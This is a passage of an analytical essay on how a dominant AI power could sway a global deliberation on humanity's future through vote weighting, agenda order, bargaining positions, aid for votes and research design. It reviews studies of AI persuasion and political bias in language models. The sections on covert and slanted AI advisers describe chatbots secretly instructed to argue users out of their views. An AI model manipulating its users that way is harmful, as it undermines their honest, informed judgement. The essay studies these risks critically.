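MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's share of the votes because AGI could make very rapid population growth possible, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest could take over. They want to weight the votes because, if every country had an equal vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

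They admit that these two features conflict over time. Suppose two countries each start with 50 million people and an equal share of the votes, and one then creates 4.95 billion digital citizens. If the shares stay fixed, each of its citizens now has a hundredth of the voting power of a citizen of the other country. Whether this is unjust or a sensible precaution depends on whether digital people count as much as biological ones, and fixing the shares in advance would settle that question before the deliberation could consider it.

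Block voting would give the founders' opinions even more weight. If 51% of Americans preferred Expand and the American delegation cast all its votes for it, about 2% of humanity would settle an ordinary question.

### Temporary rules

Under the draft treaty, the members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The reasoning, like the case for the long reflection, is that people will design a better government after they have thought about it longer and can ask advanced AI for help.

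Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from its partners, which meant some European support. For a few of these, after 60 days of deadlock, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40%.

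A dominant power has given up its majority on schedule at least once. But the United States still needed its partners, because foreign governments had to build the ground stations or let American companies build them. It was also competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries. An enforcer with a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone's cooperation or goodwill.

Temporary rules can also shape permanent ones. Intelsat's interim agreement required negotiators of the permanent agreement to keep its principle of a single global system. If Forethought's charter reached its deadline without a successor and the old voting shares continued, the United States would lose little by letting the talks fail.

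Membership would be harder to exploit if the groups closed the list and fixed the voting formula before anyone knew which plans were popular. They could also require delegations to divide their votes in proportion to opinion at home. A more radical option is to draw delegates by lot from all of humanity, which would still allow the coalition to run the restraint. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen this way would include about 90 from Forethought's nine founding countries, and its support for any plan would usually be within three percentage points of the world's.

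### The order of the votes

Even a perfectly representative assembly needs an agenda-setter to decide which proposals come to a vote and in what order. In the three-group example, the agenda-setter can determine the result without excluding anyone or misreporting votes.

Group A ranks the plans Expand, Stay, Divide; B ranks them Stay, Divide, Expand; and C ranks them Divide, Expand, Stay. If the groups compare the plans two at a time, Stay beats Divide with the support of A and B, Divide beats Expand with the support of B and C, and Expand beats Stay with the support of A and C. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785.

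Suppose the agenda-setter puts Stay against Divide first, and then the winner against Expand. If people vote sincerely, backing whichever of the two plans they prefer, Stay wins the first vote and Expand wins the second. But group B can foresee that Stay would lose to Expand, B's last choice, and that Divide would beat Expand. B therefore votes for Divide in the first round, although it likes Stay better, and Divide wins both votes.

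| First vote | The winner then meets | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or Divide | Expand | Expand | Divide |
| Expand or Stay | Divide | Divide | Stay |
| Divide or Expand | Stay | Stay | Expand |

The plan that enters last always wins if voters are sincere and never wins if they look ahead. Strategic voting doesn't protect the groups here, because the agenda-setter can still get any of the three results by changing the order, as long as it can predict whether people will vote sincerely or look ahead. An enforcer that wanted Expand would hold it back until the end if it expected sincere voting, and put it against Divide in the first round if it expected people to look ahead.

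### Levine and Plott's flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried to use the agenda to influence their own flying club's choice of a new fleet of aircraft. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. The members still disagreed strongly, and they planned to settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting. They couldn't compare every pair of fleets, since 300 options make 44,850 pairs, but nine yes-or-no questions can reduce as many as 512 options to one. Levine and Plott had a say in the agenda and preferences about the planes, so they designed a series of questions about the fleet's features that they expected to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

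A single meeting can't show that the agenda determined the choice, since the members might have picked that fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they paid committee members different amounts for different outcomes, so that they knew everyone's preferences. By changing the agenda, they could change what a committee chose. They modelled voters as following one of three rules when a question divided the options into two sets: voters backed the set containing their favourite, avoided the set containing their least favourite, or backed the set that was better on average. They concluded that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control the decision within some range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

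The method applies easily to the deliberation, where humanity would probably vote on principles before details. Suppose voters always back the side that contains their favourite plan, and then vote sincerely between the remaining plans.

- If the opening question is whether humanity should ever leave the solar system, A and C vote to leave. Divide then beats Expand.
- If the opening question is whether humanity should remain one civilisation, A and B vote yes. Expand then beats Stay.
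- If the opening question is whether settlement should begin soon, B and C vote no. Stay then beats Divide.

Any of these questions would be a sensible one to start with, so a biased choice would be very hard to prove. If voters avoid the side containing their least favourite plan, the questions would lead to Stay, Divide and Expand respectively. The enforcer would therefore still need to know how people make up their minds.

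### McKelvey's theorem

Real plans would differ in degree as well as in kind. The political scientist Richard McKelvey modelled such choices by treating each possible policy as a point in a space whose dimensions are separate issues. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. He proved that if there are at least two issues and every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The second condition almost always holds under these assumptions. He extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979).

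Three votes can produce strange results. Suppose groups A, B and C must choose how fast to settle space and how much power to give local communities. If we write a policy as (speed, local power), A's ideal is (20, 10). B wants to go slowly, so its ideal is (10, 10), and C wants strong local power, so its ideal is (15, 19). The current policy, (15, 13), is a reasonable compromise.

| Policy | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's | Who votes for it over the previous policy |
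|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 13) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Starting point |
| (15, 8) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | A and B |
| (6, 13) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 10.8 | B and C |
| (24, 23) | 13.6 | 19.1 | 9.8 | A and C |

Each proposal wins by two groups to one, yet all three groups end up further from their ideals than they started. The final policy settles space faster than even A wants and gives communities more power than even C wants.

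### Limits on the agenda-setter

McKelvey's agenda-setter has to know everyone's preferences. The voters have to vote sincerely, notice even tiny improvements and accept as many votes as the agenda requires. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows how much the agenda-setter's power depends on these conditions.

One safeguard is to have the existing policy enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally does. The winner of the earlier votes would then have to beat (15, 13), and (24, 23) would lose to it unanimously. Announcing the whole agenda in advance also helps, because voters can then look ahead. Feld and colleagues cite a proof by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast that a fixed agenda can't lead voters who look ahead to any policy that the existing one "covers". One policy covers another if it beats that policy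 and does at least as well as it against every other policy. This result excludes (24, 23), but it doesn't protect the groups in the circle of Expand, Stay and Divide, where no plan covers any other.

Feld and colleagues also measure how much freedom an agenda-setter has. A median line has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side of it, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For the three ideal points above, the yolk is the circle that fits exactly inside their triangle, with a radius of about 2.9. A single vote can move the policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. The policy (24, 23) is about 13.5 from the centre. If the yolk had a radius of 0.1, reaching a policy that far out would take at least 68 votes, and in practice probably many more, with proposals jumping so wildly across the space that people would notice.

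These results suggest that an agenda-setter would find it much easier to choose between moderate policies than to impose an extreme one. But the deliberation might offer only a few plans, without the many intermediate options that draw outcomes toward the centre. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* also reports that agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when the analysis includes all the types of agenda that real legislatures use.

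All this power depends on there being no unbeaten option. If group C came to prefer Stay to Expand, while still liking Divide best, Stay would beat both other plans and win whatever the order of the votes, whether or not people looked ahead. *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) reports experiments in which committees mostly chose as the theory of unbeaten options predicts, both under ordinary majority rule and under a "closed rule", which restricts amendments.

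If three equal groups picked their rankings of three plans at random, their preferences would form a circle only one time in 18. With ten plans and a very large number of voters, every plan would lose to at least one other about half the time. Real opinions aren't random, and some political theorists hope that discussion brings enough agreement about what is at stake to prevent such circles. Ingham (2013) sees neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to expect this. Even if discussion does have that effect, C's change of mind would make Stay the winner, so an enforcer able to arrange it wouldn't need to control the agenda.

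The simplest protection is to draw the order of votes by lot, in public, after the list of proposals has closed. Each of the three plans would then have an equal chance. That is fair to the groups, but a lottery would decide the future of humanity. Drawing lots also doesn't affect who writes the proposals, so any sizeable minority should be able to add one.

Voters could also rank all the plans at once and let a published formula determine the winner. In a perfect circle with equal groups, any formula that treats all plans equally and all voters equally produces a three-way tie, which at least shows that majority opinion hasn't settled the matter. An 80% threshold would prevent the circle too, because no plan in the example has more than two-thirds support against another, but the outcome would then depend on the default instead.

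### What each side gets if talks fail

The groups may prefer to negotiate, especially if the outcome is some division of resources like the deals between galaxies that Ord mentions. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can share something if they agree. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over these points. He showed that it is the only one to satisfy four conditions: the deal wastes nothing, it treats identical parties identically, it doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its satisfaction, and it doesn't change when options that weren't chosen are removed.

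Suppose the parties are dividing 100 units of resources and each values every unit equally. If their disagreement points are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first party receives

(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of resources and share equally whatever an agreement adds. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the resources 50–50. If one party is the enforcer and would get 60 without a deal, while the other would get 10, an agreement creates 30 extra units. Each side takes 15 of them, and the final division is 75–25. The enforcer can get this larger share without threatening anyone or mentioning its strength, because both sides know what will happen if they walk away, and the weaker side's negotiator has good reason to take that into account.

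Under the formula, ordinary enforcement could also affect the bargain, because the enforcer gains half a unit for each unit it removes from the other side's disagreement point. If a tighter ban on rocket engines reduced the weaker party's prospects from 10 to 0, the division would become 80–20, even if the ban had a sound safety reason and applied to everyone.

Fear that negotiations will fail can also reduce a party's share. Suppose both disagreement points are zero, but the second party's satisfaction rises only with the square root of what it receives, so its first few units matter far more to it than its last. Nash's solution then gives it about 33 of 100 units and the other party 67. A people that desperately needed some territory of its own would therefore get less than one that could easily go without a deal.

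Economists disagree about how to interpret a disagreement point. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton distinguished what the parties receive while talks continue from what one of them could get by leaving for good. In their theory, the option to leave affects the deal only if leaving would give that party more than it would otherwise receive. If the enforcer could get its 60 units only by walking out, the theory predicts that it would receive 60 rather than 75. Their laboratory results fitted the theory better than an equal division of the gains. But an enforcer that lived comfortably under the restraint while others waited would enjoy much of its advantage during the talks, which makes the 75–25 division more plausible.

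### Agreements before anyone knows who is strongest

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the same point about deliberation in general. People decide what they want collectively partly through compromise, and the terms of a compromise depend on the balance of power at the time. He imagines Alice and Bob, who start talking before either knows who will become more influential. Their careful discussion is slow, while competition around them speeds up, and one becomes far stronger before they can agree on anything. Both would have preferred to promise early on to treat each other with respect, but the stronger one no longer has a reason to make that promise.

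Christiano broadly proposes keeping competition from affecting deliberation at all. For bargaining in particular, he suggests that people in a hurry make a minimal agreement and leave the details for later. They might agree to stay ignorant of who won until they reach a fuller settlement, or to divide resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have decided if they had never found out. He considers these approaches possible but fairly weird, and he worries less about this problem than about persuasion.

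An early agreement is also less attractive to some groups than to others. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of becoming the enforcer, and the enforcer will get 75 units while the other group gets 25. Waiting is worth 50 units on average, the same as an equal split now. A group that values each extra unit less than the last would prefer the certain 50. But a group that values the hundredth galaxy as much as the first, as someone who adds up everyone's welfare might, has no reason to prefer the equal split to waiting. If both groups overestimate their chance of winning at 70%, each expects 60 units from waiting, and neither will sign.

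The best time for such an agreement is therefore while the race still looks open and people admit how uncertain the outcome is. Even then, the agreement would depend on the winner keeping a promise that nobody could enforce.

The groups could also raise the weaker parties' disagreement points. A rule that guaranteed each of the two parties 30 units if talks failed would bring the division back to 50–50, whatever the enforcer might have taken on its own. Forethought's draft treaty takes a small step in this direction by promising countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources. The guarantee would have to specify an amount, since an enforcer could interpret "fair" in its own favour.

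### Aid for votes

A power that can't win the argument can pay for votes, and the United Nations Security Council offers good evidence of this. The Council has five permanent members with vetoes and ten elected members that serve for two years. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that when a developing country won one of the elected seats, its aid from the United States rose by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%.

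Aid to a country went up when it won a seat on the Security Council and fell back almost as soon as it left. Need is a poor explanation for that pattern, because countries don't become poorer for only the two years of their term. For a typical country, the increase in American aid was about $16 million in an average year and about $45 million in years when the Council made a lot of news. UN aid also increased, mainly through UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, over which the United States has long had great influence.

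Later studies found similar effects at lending institutions in which the United States is the largest shareholder. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland reported in 2009 that elected Council members were more likely to receive loans from the International Monetary Fund, and found some evidence that these loans came with fewer conditions. They also found that members got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. A dominant power can therefore reward friendly governments through bodies that are supposed to be independent of it.

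None of this shows how often the money changed a vote, because most Council resolutions pass unanimously or nearly so, and some governments would have supported the American position without being paid. Yemen's case is more direct. In 1990 it voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States then cut off about $70 million in annual aid, so the other elected members could see that opposing it might lose them aid too.

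The benefits may also go to leaders rather than to the people they represent. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that countries elected to the Council went on to have slower economic growth, less democracy and less press freedom than comparable countries that weren't elected. If delegates to the deliberation behaved the same way, a government could give up its people's place in the long-run future in exchange for a few years of benefits for its leaders.

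The enforcer would have far more to offer than $45 million. If Forethought's project made a profit of $10 trillion a year, the part of the equity divided equally among all countries in good standing would pay each of about 190 countries some $2.6 billion a year, or $2,600 per person in a country of a million. The board decides who is in good standing, so a small country's delegates would have a strong reason to stay on friendly terms with the board's largest member, even if nobody ever linked the payments to a vote.

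Buying a majority can also be inexpensive. In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers that depend on whether a vote turns out to be decisive. Suppose nine delegates would each lose 10 units if Expand won. The enforcer promises 11 units to any delegate whose vote for Expand proves decisive, and a token payment to anyone else who votes for it. Each delegate then does better by voting for Expand, whatever the others do. If its vote is decisive, it gains 1 unit overall, and if not, it receives the token without affecting the result. All nine therefore vote for Expand, no single vote is decisive, and the enforcer pays only nine tokens for a result that loses the delegates 90 units in total.

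That scheme works only if the enforcer can see how each delegate voted, so a secret ballot would defeat it. But a secret ballot would also prevent citizens from checking on their own delegates, and the enforcer could still offer everyone a reward if Expand wins. A better protection is to remove the enforcer's discretion over benefits. If a formula fixed each country's share of medicines, computing power and profits before the deliberation began, and only a breach of the restraint could reduce that share, the enforcer would have much less to bargain with. It could still make private offers to individual delegates, which is another argument for a large assembly with a short term.

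## Information, persuasion and AI advisers

Delegates who can't be bribed still have to learn about Expand, Stay and Divide from somewhere. A dominant power would probably pay for much of the research, own the best laboratories and supply the AI systems that people ask for advice, so it could change what humanity decides without lying.

### Steering with honest research

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must tell the judge everything an investigation finds, but who chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to 50%. The paper shows that the prosecutor can design the investigation so that the judge convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty, even though the judge knows why the prosecutor chose this design and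 makes no mistakes in reasoning.

An enforcer that favoured Expand could use the same method. Suppose the deliberators think there is a 30% chance that Expand is safe, in the sense that distant settlements would never threaten Earth or one another, and will accept it once that chance reaches 50%. The enforcer pays for a study that always returns "safe" when Expand is safe, and returns "safe" 3 times in 7 when it isn't. In 100 cases, with Expand safe in 30 of them, the results would be as follows.

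| Verdict | Expand is safe | Expand is not safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Unsafe" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The study returns a "safe" verdict 60% of the time, and Expand is actually safe in half of those cases. That just meets the 50% chance of safety the deliberators require, so they choose Expand 60% of the time. They would choose it 30% of the time if the study always found the truth, and never if there were no study. Real research could work this way if researchers tested for only some of the possible dangers. A safe plan would always pass, but so would a dangerous plan whose danger they hadn't tested for.

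The study doesn't make the deliberators more likely to choose correctly. Without it, they would reject Expand and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, they are still right in 70, accepting a safe plan in 30 cases and rejecting an unsafe one in 40.

The model assumes that everyone starts from the same 30% and revises it correctly by Bayes' rule. The enforcer has to choose the study before knowing the answer, tell everyone how it works and publish the findings whatever the result. It can't offer payments or make threats. Most of these assumptions protect the deliberators, so a real enforcer that could hide a study's design or withhold an unfavorable result could influence them more. The shared starting point is less realistic, because Groups A and B disagree partly about what is worth wanting, and no experiment would settle that. The method therefore works best on factual questions that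 decide the vote.

A stricter standard of proof limits the gain. If the deliberators start at probability *p* and require *t*, the best study succeeds with probability *p*/*t*, as long as *p* is below *t*. Requiring 90% certainty would cut Expand's chances from 60% to 33%, close to the 30% it would have if everyone knew the truth. An 80% voting rule has a similar effect. If voters' personal standards are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a plan gets 80% of the votes only when the shared estimate reaches 80%, so the best study succeeds 37.5% of the time.

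An enforcer that preferred Stay would do better to fund no research. The deliberators already reject Expand at 30%, so an informative study could only hurt the enforcer's cause. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that, in general, persuasion doesn't benefit the persuader when people would already do what the persuader wants. Leaving the question unstudied lowers Expand's chances from 30% to zero. The slanted study changes them by the same amount in the other direction, but outsiders would find a missing study harder to notice.

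*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption of honest reporting. In its model, an official body such as a central bank publishes a genuine report with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever the country's leader wants. If the deliberators think there is a 20% chance that the enforcer dictated the verdict on Expand, the enforcer can make up for their suspicion with a more accurate study, one that passes an unsafe plan only 2 times in 7, and Expand still wins 60% of the time. If they think the chance is above 3 in 7, no "safe" verdict can make them 50% confident that Expand is safe, and it never wins. An enforcer therefore has a selfish reason to keep its research bodies mostly independent.

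### Rival studies

Group B can pay for research too. After the enforcer's "safe" verdict, the deliberators put the probability that Expand is safe at exactly 50%, so even slight further evidence could change their decision. B might look for a rare sign that appears in 1% of safe cases and never in unsafe ones. B will almost certainly not find it, so the estimate will fall to 49.7% and the deliberators will reject Expand.

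The enforcer could answer with a study that leaves a bigger margin, and B would then need a better study. As long as any doubt remains, the losing side can gain from more evidence. The contest ends only when everybody knows whether Expand is safe, and Expand then wins 30% of the time, as it should. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved general results of this kind in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017).

Their result holds only if the rivals have opposed interests and can each run any study they like. If the restraint forbids test flights, B can't check the enforcer's claims about engines. If only the enforcer has computers large enough to simulate a thousand years of settlement, its 60% figure may go unchallenged. Guaranteeing each group a research budget and access to the same data and machines would therefore protect the deliberation more than requiring the enforcer's scientists to be fair.

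### AI against expert persuaders

Real people don't apply Bayes' rule, and how much a persuader says can matter more than how good the evidence is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

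| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who had worked for the charity.

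Speed explains much of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

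If the enforcer supplied everyone's AI, equal access would not make the debate fair, because whoever controls a model can decide which positions it will argue for. Even if no one did this, groups using different models could be unequally matched. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found the Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Limiting all advocates' AI to human speed would remove most of its advantage over skilled people, but everyone would get less information.

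When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The change in charitable giving disappeared within five months.

The effect on a deliberation lasting decades depends on whether the 1.9 points would keep fading. If they faded at the same rate, about a tenth of the original effect would remain after a year. Someone who had one such conversation every year for twenty years would then be only about 14 points from their original view just after the last one, compared with 13 after the first. But if the 1.9 points were permanent and added up, twenty conversations would leave a lasting shift of 38 points. A single follow-up isn't enough to tell which is true. If the effect keeps fading, the danger lies in the weeks before a vote, and a power that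 had behaved well for 99 years could still decide the outcome in the last month. Spreading the final vote over several rounds, a year or more apart, would make such a campaign much more expensive.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An enforcer might prefer an AI adviser that persuaded people gently without ever admitting it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

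Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise enough that the true change in votes could be zero, although covert persuasion's effect on the finer opinion scale was statistically significant.

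Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who were likely to see more mentions were no more persuaded. Each mention was also a remark of about 50 words in a conversation about something else, which is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which Velez and colleagues consider a commercial deterrent.

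Little of this would protect a deliberation. Delegates would ask their advisers about Expand every day, so a slanted adviser would not need to wait for the subject to come up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This experiment is probably the better guide to what a biased adviser could do. The commercial deterrent would also disappear if the enforcer's AI was much better than any other, because dissatisfied users would have no comparable alternative.

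Over decades, the covert result is more reassuring for the general public than for delegates. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time, so they don't justify multiplying 1 point by the number of eight-week periods in a century. Still, 1 point could matter in a vote close to its threshold, and people consult AI more as a decision approaches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day.

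People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in contests they had heard little about, such as elections for judges. A deliberation would include many such votes, on procedures, budgets and definitions. As with the order of votes in the flying club, an early vote on an obscure question can settle the final one, and voters would rely most on an adviser for such questions.

Telling people that a message comes from AI offers little protection against being persuaded by it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, though most participants believed the labels.

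AI may also affect how firmly people hold a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that AI could strengthen those beliefs, even when they told it to try. Some loss of confidence would suit a period of reflection. But if an adviser made everyone less sure, fewer people would feel ready to vote for an irreversible launch, and a default of "continue unless 80% vote to end" would in effect count their doubt as support for Stay.

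### Help with writing and with compromise

An adviser can also influence people by helping them say what they think. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same effect on other political questions in later experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't prevent the shift.

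A delegate who drafted speeches with a slanted AI assistant for thirty years might therefore come to believe them, much as Ikenberry and Kupchan thought leaders come to believe in policies they have to defend. Nobody has run an experiment lasting anywhere near thirty years.

AI can also help people agree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads each person's opinion, drafts a statement for the whole group and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. This did not happen in groups that exchanged opinions directly, without a mediator. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggests a possible reason. People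 in its experiments were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile towards the other side, when they thought an AI had written it.

But in Tessler's experiments, support for the majority's position also rose after deliberation, even though the system included minority criticisms in its drafts. A mediator used throughout the deliberation could gradually absorb a small group's plan into a larger group's. It would also have to choose between drafts that everyone might accept. "No ship leaves until we understand the risks" and "ships may leave once we understand the risks" could both win wide support from groups A and B, but they suggest different defaults. If the enforcer ran the mediator, the enforcer's preference could determine the choice without any participant objecting.

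### Whose values the advisers carry

Language models learn from text that people wrote and from training that a company designed. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this affects the moral judgements in models' answers. Models from different parts of the world disagreed, and the same model judged differently when questioned in another language. Chinese models built for users in China also judged differently from those built for users abroad, which suggests that the intended market matters as well as the maker's nationality.

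Tests from 2026 also show political leanings within one country, but their results differ on which way each model leans. In June, Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all its answers to a set of American political questions. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as conservative, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

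In October, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarised a test by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI replied that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

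Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of the Swedish election. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, producing about 148,000 texts, and compared these with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender, which the release connects with Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views.

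These studies tested different model versions and gave them different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A model that writes a balanced essay can still show a strong preference when forced to choose. Grok's results are some evidence that an owner can deliberately shift a model's answers, although they don't distinguish Musk's influence from that of the websites Grok searched, which included conservative voter guides.

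Like Convovo, an overworked delegate with a vote in ten minutes would often ask for a recommendation, not an essay. An adviser that usually recommended the middle position wouldn't be neutral either, because the middle position between leaving now and never leaving is to wait, which suits group B.

### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and adds instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its consumer app. It tests this by giving the model pairs of requests that differ only in political direction. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking Claude to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and then that the Act weakens it. The model fails if one answer is three careful paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points.

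The even-handedness test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a drop in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

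In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for all three of its 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), on an automated news site, describes a small outside check that used a grader not made by Anthropic. Two of the models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that was fair on only 92% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

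OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and some with a strong slant. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in real use showed signs of political bias, though most of those answers have nothing to do with politics.

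The two companies' results aren't comparable, and each company tested its own products. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias. Results also depend on the grader. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded the same kind of answers and sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

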